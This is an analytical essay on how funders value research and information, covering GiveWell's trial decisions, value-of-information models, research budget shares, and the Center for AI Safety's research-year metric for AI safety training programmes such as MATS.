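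The spreadsheet appears to count the chance of funding without a trial twice. The 20% chance of moving money to glasses already includes the 30% chance that GiveWell would otherwise have spent nothing on them. If GiveWell would have spent nothing, a good result would release the full $34.4 million a year, but the spreadsheet counts only 30% of it. It makes the same reduction in the opposite case. Counting each chance once exactly doubles the value, to about 25x after the adjustments.

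The calculation overstates the grant's value by starting the benefits immediately, although GiveWell expected two-year results around June 2028, four years after the grant. A four-year wait lowers the estimate from 13x to about 11x, close to the 10.4x average of the future cost-effectiveness bars GiveWell assumed. June 2028 was also optimistic, because GiveWell gave only a 40% chance that the researchers would finish collecting data by then.

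GiveWell's account of the grant also fits poorly with the $24 million a year in the spreadsheet. According to the grant page, GiveWell would have made only "relatively small grants" for eyeglasses without the trial. If that means $5 million a year, a bad result could redirect at most $5 million, while a good one would release another $29 million. More than nine-tenths of the trial's value would then come from a good result. GiveWell's own forecast was more modest than either version. It gave a 60% chance that the trial would lead to at least $10 million in eyeglasses grants in total by June 2029.

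A trial's value can come mainly from the chance of a good result, even when the program is already being funded. For a $10 million trial of vouchers for water chlorination, GiveWell assumed it would spend $46 million a year on chlorination if it learned nothing. It gave a 15% chance to a bad result, which would cut that spending by $14 million a year, a 15% chance to a good result, which would add $39 million a year, and a 70% chance that the trial would change nothing. Each dollar moved would gain 2x, so the expected gain is 0.15 × 2 × ($14 million + $39 million) = $15.9 million a year. Over ten years, discounted at 5%, the trial's value comes to 12x, about three-quarters of it from the good result.

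### What earlier studies changed

New Incentives gives small cash payments to parents in northern Nigeria who bring their babies for routine vaccinations. GiveWell paid $4 million for a trial covering 167 clinics. According to Brown, the programme raised vaccination rates by 14 percentage points for measles, 16 for tuberculosis and 21 for the combined vaccine against five diseases. The increase in the share of children fully vaccinated was 1.7 times GiveWell's earlier guess. GiveWell has since given more than $100 million to the programme, which has expanded to 11 states.

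The result surprised GiveWell. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Endline Evaluation of New Incentives RCT* (2020) records its forecasts from before the final survey, when GiveWell's best guess for the programme was 5x and it gave a 5% chance that New Incentives would be a top charity at 10x or better by November 2020. In 2020 GiveWell named New Incentives a top charity and estimated the programme at about 11x.

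The full cost of the answer was more than $4 million, because the programme had to keep running during the trial. GiveWell's *New Incentives — General Support (November 2017)* describes a further $5.9 million for this. GiveWell (2020) added up to $1.9 million to cover the last months and the time needed to assess the results. The total is nearly $12 million, though some of it directly helped the children whose parents received payments.

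Money moved is a poor measure of a trial's value, because the money would have done good elsewhere. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) puts total funding for New Incentives since 2020 at over $120 million. If New Incentives was 11x and the money would otherwise have gone to 10x programmes, the gain is $120 million at the benchmark, or about 10x on the $12 million. GiveWell now thinks its first grants were about twice as cost-effective as it had expected. If the same is true of all the later funding, the return is about 120x. The improvement came mostly from the cost per child, which fell by half as the programme grew and the Nigerian currency lost value. The trial had not measured this fall in cost.

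No Lean Season shows the value of a negative result. The programme offered farm workers in Bangladesh interest-free loans to travel for work during the hungry months before harvest. Two of three small trials had found that it worked, and in late 2017 GiveWell made it a top charity at about 5x. By then a larger trial, to which GiveWell contributed $250,000, was testing the programme at full scale across 110 branches of the lending organisation. The programme offered loans to 158,155 households in 2017, up from 16,268 the year before, and the trial found no effect on migration that year.

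GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* explains how the finding changed its estimate. GiveWell had assumed that the programme at scale would cause 80% as much extra migration as the best earlier trial. It lowered this figure to 40%, which halved the estimated cost-effectiveness, and removed the programme from its list of top charities in 2018. In the trial's second year, the programme raised migration by 12 percentage points. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) compares this with 25 to 40 points in the pilots and attributes the decline to how the programme delegated authority to the agents who implemented it. GiveWell had earlier reported that the researchers suspected loan officers of favouring people who would have travelled anyway.

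Brown estimates that without the trial GiveWell would probably have sent the programme $5 million a year. If the programme was really 2.5x, moving that money to a 5x programme gained as much each year as spending $12.5 million at the benchmark, which is 50 times GiveWell's share of the trial's cost. Others paid the rest of the cost, so the return on the whole trial was lower. The gain may also have lasted only a year or two. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* reports that Evidence Action, the charity behind the programme, closed it in 2019 after ending its contract with the local partner over alleged bribery. Finding a new partner was too expensive given the trial's results, so both the trial and the end of the contract contributed to the closure.

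A study can also change the values a funder uses to compare everything else it might fund. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* describes a survey of 1,800 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya about how they would trade saving a life against giving people cash. One set of questions implied that preventing a young child's death was worth 143 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year, and another implied 318 times. GiveWell had been using about 50, and after the survey it moved to 100.

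GiveWell (2020) doubted much of the data, noting that respondents valued seven- and eight-year-olds far above six- and nine-year-olds, for no reason it could find, and that many put the value of a life above $10 million. It adopted a figure below either survey estimate. The new figure still roughly doubled the value of preventing a young child's death relative to raising incomes, which affects every comparison between a health programme and a cash programme. The formula for the value of information cannot give the value of a survey like this, because the survey changes the units in which the formula measures gains.

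Studies sometimes produce useful information by accident. GiveWell had expected about half the people near Evidence Action's chlorine dispensers to use them. A study in Kenya that GiveWell had funded for another purpose happened to cover some of the same villages and found much lower use. After further checks, GiveWell concluded that about a sixth of people used the dispensers. No calculation of the Kenyan study's value had included this discovery. The spreadsheet for the voucher trial listed dispensers at 10.8x on average, but if their benefit is proportional to use, the true figure was under 4x.

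GiveWell now buys information regularly. *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) puts its spending on new randomised trials at about $10 million a year. The 18 information grants GiveWell made in 2025, worth about $39 million, also included pilots and surveys. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 26* describes a trial in Bauchi, Nigeria, that sent 3,000 people door to door with a cheap treatment for dehydration from diarrhoea. They reached about 80% of households with young children, and GiveWell is considering funding the deliveries at scale. The episode also describes a survey in six Indian cities that measured how much iron-fortified flour people eat and who in the household eats it, which helped GiveWell decide to renew a grant.

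### Two outside calculations

GiveWell's inputs are mostly guesses about its own future decisions. Outsiders have instead tried to derive the value of information from the uncertainty in its cost-effectiveness estimates. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* estimated the value of knowing the exact cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly, a cash-transfer charity. It found that this information is worth buying only if the money at stake is at least 7 trillion times the price. With all of GiveWell's 2025 spending at stake, the information would be worth less than a hundredth of a cent, because GiveDirectly was so far behind the other charities that almost no finding could have put it ahead.

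Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao spent about 300 hours on a wider version for a GiveWell contest for criticism of its work. They replaced the single numbers in GiveWell's models of five charities with probability distributions, then repeatedly drew a random value for each charity and gave all the money to the one with the highest value. On average, this did 0.0077 more of GiveWell's units of good per dollar than always choosing the charity with the highest mean. GiveWell could spend up to 11.25% of its budget on perfect information about all five before the cost outweighed the gain.

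The table converts their estimates into multiples of GiveWell's benchmark. The last column shows the share of the budget worth spending to learn one charity's true value, with the other four charities' values fixed at their averages.

| Charity | Average | 95% range | Most worth spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller International | 18.2x | 13.9x–24.4x | 0.75% |
| New Incentives | 15.6x | 4.1x–34.9x | 10.3% |
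| Against Malaria Foundation | 11.5x | 7.0x–18.4x | 0.4% |
| Malaria Consortium | 9.5x | 5.9x–13.5x | 0% |
| GiveDirectly | 1.1x | 0.5x–2.0x | 0% |

The two calculations use the same formula and agree about GiveDirectly, but their totals differ because the wider one includes charities whose ranges overlap. Nearly all of its 11.25% comes from New Incentives, which was second on average but had the widest range, so a study had a fair chance of moving it into first place.

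GiveWell later raised its estimate for GiveDirectly three- or fourfold, which provided an unplanned test of both calculations. According to GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024), the increase changed no grants, because the programmes GiveWell funds were still at least twice as cost-effective as GiveDirectly. The outside calculation was therefore right about the decision, but its margin of 7 trillion was far too confident. If the range in the table follows a lognormal curve, the usual skewed shape, it gave about a 1-in-800 chance that the true figure was above 3x. A commenter had already warned that the margin reflected certainty within the model and ignored the chance that the model was wrong.

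Information about cash became more valuable once cash rose in the ranking and the bar fell. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* describes a $4.6 million grant to test three versions of the programme against a bar of 6x for work on incomes. One pairs household transfers with grants to local businesses, one targets the poorest young adults, and one adds footbridges so that remote communities can reach markets. Cash at 3x to 4x needs to become only about twice as cost-effective to pass, whereas GiveDirectly needed a roughly elevenfold gain to match the Against Malaria Foundation in the table.

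The 11.25% also depends on the shape of the distributions. When a charity's range included negative values or very long tails, Nolan and colleagues assumed they had made a mistake and trimmed the range, which lowers the value of information. They also assumed that one charity would get all the money. They think that modelling each country separately, with caps on how much each programme can absorb, would probably give a higher figure. But no real study gives perfect information, so they suggest spending about a tenth of the 11.25% limit, or 1.1% of the budget.

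GiveWell spent about 9% of its 2025 total on information grants, which is close to the upper limit and well above the suggested 1.1%. That doesn't show that it overspends, because much of the money goes to programmes outside the five. Rokebrand's rough three-day analysis of a fistula hospital network in Ethiopia, which GiveWell had not evaluated, put the limit for that charity alone at 17% of the budget. The charity's estimated average cost-effectiveness was close to that of the best charity on the list, and the estimate was very uncertain.

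Nolan and colleagues also showed how to decide what to measure. For each input, they calculated how much more good per dollar the funder could expect to do if it knew that input exactly while the others stayed uncertain. Economists call this the expected value of partial perfect information. For the fistula charity, the most valuable inputs to learn were the number of midwives it trains each year and how much of their careers those midwives spend working elsewhere. Studying the surgery's success rate instead would probably have helped the funder's decision less.

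### Research that adds a new option

The calculations above all assume that a study helps the funder choose among existing programmes, and that the funder knows roughly what each one costs and how much money it could use. Research that invents something creates a new option, and the funder cannot estimate a probability distribution for a programme that nobody has thought of.

When research aims at a named product, a funder can still estimate the value of the information. The atorvastatin trial in effect tests one new option, prescribing the drug, against the present treatment. In the calculation, the chance of success replaces the chance of a positive result, and the gain in health replaces the gain from moving money. A failed trial would also be useful, because it would save the cost of Phase 3.

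For open-ended research, the method can only show how likely success must be for the research to be worth funding. Suppose $2 million might lead to a 20x programme that absorbs $10 million a year for ten years, starting ten years after the example trial's benefits would have begun. Success would be worth $10 million × (20 − 10) × 8.11 ÷ 1.48, or about $548 million at the benchmark. Spending the $2 million at 10x would produce $20 million, so the research is worth funding if its chance of success is above 3.6%. The calculation can't show whether the chance is 4% or 0.4%, and the funder has no earlier trial of the idea to consult.

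The method also counts mainly what the funder will do with the answer. GiveWell adds 20% or 30% to the funder's own gain to account for other people's use of a trial, figures it calls assumptions. For New Incentives, it estimated only a 5% chance that another funder would cite the results in a recommendation on similar vaccination payments, or in planning research, by the end of 2024. A small allowance is reasonable when a trial answers one funder's question about one programme. When research produces a new scientific method or a new kind of vaccine, other people's use may be almost the whole benefit, and adding 20% would miss most of it.

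## How much of a budget to spend on research

A funder who can value individual projects still has to decide how much to spend on research in total. Money spent on research can't do good immediately in other ways, so the research is worthwhile only if it makes later spending do enough extra good to make up for that loss. Jack Malde, who writes a blog on economics and ethics, built a small model of this trade-off.

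### Malde's break-even condition

Suppose a funder has the same budget every year for n years, and its best existing programme turns each year's budget into 1 unit of good. The funder spends the first m years' budgets on research, which helps nobody during that time. With probability p the research finds a programme k times as good, and the funder pays for that one in the remaining n − m years. Otherwise it goes back to the old programme. The research is worth doing if

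(n − m) × (1 + p(k − 1)) > n

or, after subtracting n − m from both sides,

p(k − 1)(n − m) > m

The left side is the extra good the funder can expect after the research, and the right side is the good it gave up in the meantime. In Malde's example, one year of research in a 50-year horizon has a 10% chance of finding a programme 1.3 times as good. Doing the research increases the expected good by less than 1%.

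Suppose instead that the research takes five years and still has a 10% chance of success. With a 20-year horizon, k must exceed 1 + 5 ÷ (0.1 × 15), or 4.3, and with a 10-year horizon it must exceed 11. Halving the horizon cuts the years in which the funder can use the discovery from 15 to 5, so the improvement, k − 1, must be three times as large. The table gives the smallest k that justifies the research for three plans, all with a 10% chance of success.

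| Research plan | 10-year horizon | 15 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget for 5 years | 11 | 6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Whole budget for 1 year | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| A tenth of the budget for 5 years | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Malde's main conclusion is that a long enough horizon justifies research even for a small improvement. That is true in the model, but discounting shortens the horizon. If a funder will give the same amount every year forever, with a 4% discount rate and a 5% yearly chance that AI makes the programme irrelevant, five years of research at the full budget requires a k of about 6.7, the same as an undiscounted horizon of about 14 years.

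The model also uses m for two different things, the cost of the research and the time it takes. Most funders keep paying for direct work while a study runs. If research takes only a share s of the budget, the right side of the condition becomes s × m, which is why the last row of the table is so much lower than the first. That row is too favorable to research because it assumes that a tenth of the money buys the same 10% chance.

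### Lieder and McGuire's simulations

In August 2022 Falk Lieder and Joel McGuire replaced Malde's single p and k with a range of possible outcomes and used a computer to search for the best split of the budget. They assumed that the average new programme is worse than the best existing one, but that new programmes vary enough for a few to be better, and that money moves to a better one when it is found.

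The simulations covered budgets from $10 million to $1 billion, with the average new programme between 10% and 110% as good as the best existing one and a standard deviation between 1% and 100%. Each combination was tested with anywhere from 0 to 1,000 research projects funded and the rest of the budget spent on the best programme then available. Results were averaged over 10,000 runs, for a total of more than 300 million runs.

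For budgets of $100 million or more, the best plan spent at least 52% of the initial annual budget on research. At $1 billion, the share was 64% to 72%. The best programme to come out of the research was 78% to 252% more cost-effective than the best one available before, and the initial budget did 23% to 56% more good than it would have without research.

The 52% share is temporary, since Lieder and McGuire put research at about 28.6% of all the money a cause will ever receive. The 52% also covers the combined spending of all a cause's funders, so one funder can rightly spend nothing on research if others spend enough. By their count, GiveWell had put 1.6% of its grant money since 2014 into projects with a research component, compared with about 25% at Open Philanthropy and 30% at the Gates Foundation. GiveWell's share has since risen, as its 2025 information grants show.

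### What the 52% depends on

The result depends heavily on how good new programmes are and how much they vary. A month earlier, Lieder, McGuire and Emily Corwin-Renner had published a model of a single research project costing between $250,000 and $2.5 million. The table gives some of its results. A return of 1 means the research does as much good as spending the money on the best existing programme. The fourth column uses a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the last uses a log-normal curve, which has the same average and spread but more very large successes.

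| Average new programme, compared with the best | Standard deviation | Chance of beating the best (normal) | Return, normal | Return, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 25% worse | 10% | 0.6% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 25% worse | 20% | 10.6% | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 50% worse | 20% | 0.6% | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 50% worse | 30% | 4.8% | 1.8 | 6.4 |

If new programmes are on average 25% worse than the best, raising the standard deviation from 10% to 20% changes research from a waste of money to very good value. Nobody has measured that standard deviation for the causes in question. The estimated returns are probably also somewhat too high. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* points out that averaging the ratio of benefit to cost gives a different answer from dividing average benefit by average cost, and that funders need the second figure. For one result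 from this model, the two methods give 19 and 12 respectively.

Commenters on the simulations argued that the assumed average for new programmes was too high. The best existing programmes are outliers, perhaps extreme ones, that funders picked from many attempts. One commenter noted that people have tried a great many interventions in global health, and only a few are more than six times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's cash transfers. A new programme drawn from the same pool would on average be much less than half as good as the best. Lieder agreed that the assumption needed checking against historical data, but replied that the average depends on the kind of research. A project that refines the best existing programme should produce something well over half as good.

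The reply is right about refinements, and the first row of the table supports it, since a standard deviation of only 2% is enough to justify one such project. But that doesn't justify spending half the budget on them. If refinements vary by 2%, the best of 50 will on average be about 4.5% better than the original. A funder with $100 million who paid $1 million for each would have spent half its money to make the other half 4.5% more effective. Only large improvements justify a large research budget, and those have to come from work that departs from the existing programmes, where the commenters' objection is strongest.

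The second assumption is that money will move to the programme the research favours. A funder who spends 52% of a budget on research has 48% left, which must do 3.25 times as much good per dollar as the old programme for the whole budget to do 56% more good than it would without research (0.48 × 3.25 = 1.56). If only half of the remainder moves to the new programme, the gain shrinks to 2%. At the lower end of Lieder and McGuire's range, where the gain is 23% if all the money moves, moving only half would leave the funder doing about 14% less good than without research. Money can fail to move because the new programme cannot absorb it, because governments are slow to adopt the programme, or because the funder has promised to support the old one. GiveWell allowed for this in its modest forecast for its eyeglasses trial.

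The simulated funder also gets its results before it has to spend the rest of the money, and loses nothing by waiting. Assume instead that the remaining 48% is in investments whose return just cancels the discount rate, and that the yearly risk from AI is again 5%. A 23% gain then disappears if the research takes more than about four years, and a 56% gain disappears after nearly nine. Atorvastatin's 18-year lag would far exceed both limits. A funder can avoid part of this loss by continuing to pay for direct work during the research, but that leaves less money to spend on what the research discovers.

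These objections lower the 52% a good deal, but there is still a case for research. When the budget is hundreds of millions of dollars, a $1 million project can pay for itself even if it has only a small chance of leading to a modest improvement. The first few projects are the easiest to justify.

### Many small trials or a few large ones

A research budget can pay for a few large projects or many small ones. The choice depends on whether outcomes are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects produce most of the total value. If outcomes follow a normal curve, going from 10 projects to 40 raises the best outcome from about 1.5 to 2.2 standard deviations above the average. If they follow a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding a value is inversely proportional to its square, the same change roughly doubles the best outcome. In Lieder and McGuire's simulations with budgets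 of at least $50 million, the best number of projects averaged 48 with normal outcomes and 111 with heavy-tailed ones.

In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) worked out when this reasoning also favours smaller trials. In an A/B test, a company shows some users a changed version of its product and compares them with everyone else. A company with a fixed number of users can test a few ideas precisely or many ideas roughly. A rough test can detect only very large effects, so testing many ideas roughly makes more sense when most of the value lies in rare big successes than when it lies in modest improvements.

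The result depends on how quickly large effects become rare. The chance that an idea's effect exceeds some large size s falls in proportion to s^(−α), so a low α means a heavy tail. A test with n users can reliably detect effects larger than some multiple of 1/√n. The total value of the effects above that threshold is proportional to n^((α − 1)/2), as long as n is small. Splitting the users among more ideas therefore raises the expected gain if α is below 3 and lowers it if α is above 3. If α is 2, the value of a test grows with the square root of its size, and splitting the users among four ideas instead of one doubles the expected gain. If α is 5, the value grows with the square of the size, and the same split cuts the gain to a quarter.

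*A/B Testing* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, estimated α from 1,466 tests on Microsoft's search engine Bing, with an average of about 20 million users per test. For the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, α was about 1.15, a very heavy tail. A test with 1 million users would have captured 75% of the value of one with 20 million, so twenty small tests would have found about 15 times as much value as one large test, if the extra ideas were equally good and cost nothing to develop. Testing 20% more ideas with the same users would have raised the gains by about 18%. But for two measures of long-run Bing use, α was close to 4, and large tests were the better choice.

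Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying the Bing figures to anti-poverty programmes. A further practical reason for caution is that their model assumes tests have no fixed cost, whereas a field trial needs staff, ethical approval and a working programme before it enrols anyone. If α is 2 and each trial has a fixed cost F, a budget B yields the most value when split across B ÷ 2F trials, so half the money goes on fixed costs. With $10 million and a fixed cost of $500,000, the best choice is ten trials of $1 million each. Four trials of $2.5 million would yield about 20% less value, as would sixteen trials of $625,000.

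Running many small trials also makes it more likely that the apparent winner was just lucky. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) explains how to correct each result using the results of all the others. A funder who tests many programmes cheaply should expect to pay for a second, larger trial of the few that did best before committing much money to them.

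### Diminishing returns and the logarithmic rule

So far the chance of success has not depended on how much the funder spends. Owen Cotton-Barratt, working for the Global Priorities Project, proposed a simple way to add this for problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. Suppose a funder believes that solving a problem will take somewhere between x and y dollars in total, and thinks each doubling within that range equally likely to contain the answer. The chance of having solved it after spending z dollars is then

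ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

If the range runs from $1 million to $1 billion, each doubling of total spending adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success (ln 2 ÷ ln 1,000 ≈ 0.10). The second $1 million therefore adds as much as the $500 million that takes the total from $500 million to $1 billion.

Spending without success lowers the odds that further spending will succeed, because the funder can rule out the easy possibilities. After $10 million without a solution, the next $1 million has about a 2% chance of success. After $100 million, it has about a 0.4% chance. In the model, each failure is a sign that the problem is hard, but Wu (2026) points out in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* that a failure may instead mean that the idea was bad. In Wu's model, the best search sometimes returns to abandoned approaches, so one failed approach is a weak reason to cut a field's budget.

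*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) turned the rule into a research budget. A problem's only funder can spend an extra dollar this year or invest it and spend it next year. Spending it now gives a chance of c ÷ z of having the solution a year earlier, where z is total spending so far and c is a constant that reflects how hard the problem looks. If a solution is worth B a year and investments earn a rate i, the two options are equally good when z = cB ÷ i. Cotton-Barratt uses c = 1/15, which corresponds roughly to an even chance of success before total spending reaches 1,000 times its present level. With i at 3%, total spending should be about twice the yearly benefit, so a solution worth $100 million a year would justify about $220 million of research in all.

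When others are also paying for the work, a dollar's expected benefit is roughly pB ÷ (R × ln(y ÷ z)). Here p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y, B is the yearly benefit of success, R is what everyone now spends each year, and z is total spending so far. Cotton-Barratt applied the formula to nuclear fusion, with R at $5 billion, B at $1,000 billion and an even chance of success before spending reaches 100 times today's total, and got $22 of benefit per dollar. Raising that multiple to 10,000 would lower the result only to about $11, because the formula uses the logarithm of the multiple. An error in p or B changes the result proportionally. The formula fails for problems that nobody could solve in the next decade or two, such as sending people to other stars.

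Whole fields seem to follow a similar rule. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, notes that the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has stayed roughly constant while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. If every doubling of a field's resources produces the same amount of progress, an extra dollar achieves ten times as much in a field that has received a tenth of the money, other things being equal. The rule is least reliable for new fields, where returns may be higher than it predicts, and for fields with few problems left to solve, where they may be lower.

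If returns diminish more slowly for direct programmes than for research, as they probably do, the logarithmic rule implies that research's share of the budget should fall as the budget grows. In Lieder and McGuire's simulations, the share rises. In 2021 Open Philanthropy assumed that the value of GiveWell's last dollar is inversely proportional to its spending raised to the power 0.375, according to *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. Doubling the spending then lowers the value of the last dollar by 23%, compared with 50% for research under the logarithmic rule. To keep the last dollar equally valuable in both uses, a funder that doubles its direct spending should raise its research spending by only about 30%. If research started at 20% of its budget, it would end up at 14%.

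The two approaches value discoveries differently. Lieder and McGuire assume in their simulations that the funder's own money pays for the new programme, so a larger budget makes each discovery more valuable. The logarithmic calculation gives a discovery the same value whatever the funder's budget. That calculation better describes a vaccine that Gavi and national governments will buy, while the simulations better describe a cheaper way to run a charity that the funder itself supports. A funder whose budget is growing should therefore raise the share it spends on research mainly for work whose results it expects to put into practice with its own money.

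## Valuing field-building by the research years it adds: AI safety

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Nobody can say what the graduates of a summer course in the field will discover, so a funder can't value the course as it would a trial, by the product or decision it leads to. Instead, the funder estimates how many years of research the course adds, weights each year by who does the work and how much the subject matters, and divides by the cost. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit that ran several such programmes, published the most explicit version of this method in July 2023. Its numbers are out of date, but the method still shows what a funder has to believe before paying for training.

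### The quality-adjusted research year

CAIS uses the quality-adjusted research year (QARY) as its unit. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines a QARY as 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning and at peak productivity, on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). An hour of a professor's time counts as ten of a scientist's, and an hour from an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of one. CAIS also rates research on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model during training) as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness.

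For one participant, the research years are

s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) q(t) dt, from t = 0 to 60 years

Here, s is the weight for the type of job and a is ability. Inside the integral, h is the share of full-time hours spent on research, r is relevance, p is productivity relative to its peak, d is the time discount and q is the chance that the person is still working in AI. The model calculates this for the career with the programme and the career without it, and attributes the difference to the programme.

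CAIS's simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Any who become scientists start work in two years and continue until year 60. The programme leads them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Each student adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years, so the programme adds 11.6, or 58 per $1 million.

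That example has no time discount. CAIS's models value research a year from now at 20% less than research today. CAIS's reasoning is that young subfields grow exponentially, so someone who joins early may be one of three people in the subject rather than one of 300. At that rate, a 60-year career counts as 4.5 research years if it starts today and 0.75 if it starts in eight years. The discount cuts the result for the ten undergraduates from 58 research years per $1 million to 2.9.

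Some researchers think the best safety work has to wait for more advanced models, so they would make the discount rate negative. If research gets 20% more valuable each year, one research year today is worth 0.23 of a research year done eight years from now. Under CAIS's rate, it is worth six.

### Four student programmes, three for professionals

The student models covered the Atlas Fellowship (ten days and a scholarship for high school students), a summer course on machine learning safety that CAIS had already discontinued, a typical group at a top university, and stipends for undergraduates doing safety research. CAIS added its assumptions one stage at a time, and the table gives the research years per $1 million after each stage.

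| Programme | Cost | Participants counted | Career odds and job type added | Ability and relevance added | Productivity, drop-out and discount added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9 million | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| Summer course | $330,000 | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| University group | $350,000 | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

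The last stage reduces the estimates by a factor of 20 to 70, mostly because of the discount. The estimate for Atlas falls most because its participants are youngest, and the one for the university group falls least because some of its members are already PhD students. Yet the four programmes rank in the same order in the last column as in the first. The discount rate therefore matters much more to a funder comparing student programmes with bed nets than to one comparing student programmes with each other.

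CAIS also modelled three programmes for people already working in machine learning, and two ways of simply paying researchers.

| Use of money | Cost | Research years added | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize contest for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
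| Paying a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Paying a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

A reader asked how one year of a scientist's time could equal 84 years. The reply was that the model assumes a scientist ten times as able as average, working on trojans, which are ten times as relevant as the standard subject. Multiplying these gives 100, which the discount and a small loss of productivity reduce to 84. The PhD student starts with the same factor of 100, which is then halved for inexperience and cut by nine-tenths for job type.

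These baselines favour direct funding by assuming that the scientist would otherwise do research of no use to safety. If somebody else would have paid for the same trojans work, the grant adds nothing. But they also put direct funding at a disadvantage, because its benefit is counted only while the salary lasts, while a student programme gets credit for decades. The baseline also depends on how talented the scientist is assumed to be. With a scientist of average ability, direct funding would produce about 17 research years per $1 million, the same as the discontinued summer course.

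### Where the inputs came from

CAIS said that its default values came from surveys of practitioners and its own staff's judgement, and that most were quick, second-hand guesses, later adjusted to be consistent with each other. The surveys collected organisers' beliefs rather than tracking participants' careers. Atlas's main organisers were too busy to check their programme's figures, so CAIS leaned towards optimism there, but Atlas still came last.

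One commenter asked CAIS to mark, for each result, which critical inputs were its own views and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys. This distinction matters most for relevance, the input with the greatest influence. CAIS estimated relevance by asking practitioners what participants worked on and how the programme had changed that. It acknowledged that this method was not robust and recommended comparing participants' research records from before and after the programme with those of a control group. CAIS says that two plausible views about relevance can change the final answer by a factor of a thousand, far more than the factor of two by which stipends beat paying a scientist.

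The social event's large estimated benefit rests on a small guess. The model credits each attendee with about half a research year, and CAIS's rough count of attendees included anyone who stayed more than five minutes. A reader who went through the code found that the event was supposed to raise the average relevance of attendees' research by 25%, apparently because 103 people each gained 0.2. The code divided that gain among 400 people although the model expected about 312, which may be an error that makes the estimate too low. The more serious problem is the 103, and the reader asked where it came from. If the true number were 10, the event would still look seventeen times as good as paying a scientist, probably more because it cost only $5,200 than because of what it achieved. CAIS warned that social events can't absorb much money.

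The models also give no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or officials, and that omission has become more serious.

### What people have measured since

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field grew from 400 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022, 300 of them technical, to about 1,100 in 2025, 600 of them technical. The QARY leaves out the work of the non-technical workers, who are now nearly half the field. A commenter thought the analysis missed dozens of organisations, and its author agreed to add those the commenter listed.

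The count can be used to check CAIS's discount rate. Technical staff doubled in three years, or grew 26% a year. If an extra researcher's value is inversely proportional to the size of the field, as the logarithmic rule implies, each year's delay reduced that value by 21%, close to the 20% CAIS assumed. An undercount would change this result only if it missed a larger share of staff in one year than in the other.

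The best-documented training programme is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which pairs about 120 fellows at a time with experienced mentors. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that MATS has had 446 fellows over four years, that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and that about 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. Fellows get 12 weeks of mentoring, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing and meals.

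Alumni themselves report more modest effects. In the 2024 survey behind *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 10% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Averaged over everyone, that is a little over a month. That alone would be poor value for money, so the case for MATS depends on its changing people's careers.

A later survey, from 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS describes it as favourably biased, since engaged and successful alumni are more likely to answer, and treats it as evidence of an upper bound. The survey data also don't seem to match the accompanying text. In several cohorts, nearly all respondents appear to work both at an AI safety organisation and at a leading AI company, but the text puts the share at AI safety organisations at 50–80% or more. The text lists connections and a stronger CV as the main benefits, but respondents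 mentioned research skill most often (32 people, against 30 for the CV and 24 for connections).

None of this shows what the same people would have done without MATS. If 70% of fellows would have entered the field anyway, an 80% rate means the programme moved one fellow in ten into it. If 40% would have, it moved four in ten and is worth four times as much. MATS selects its fellows, and many had probably decided on the field before they applied. More than one programme may also take credit for the same career. Of 647 people who had attended one of nine AI safety fellowships, 139 had attended at least one other.

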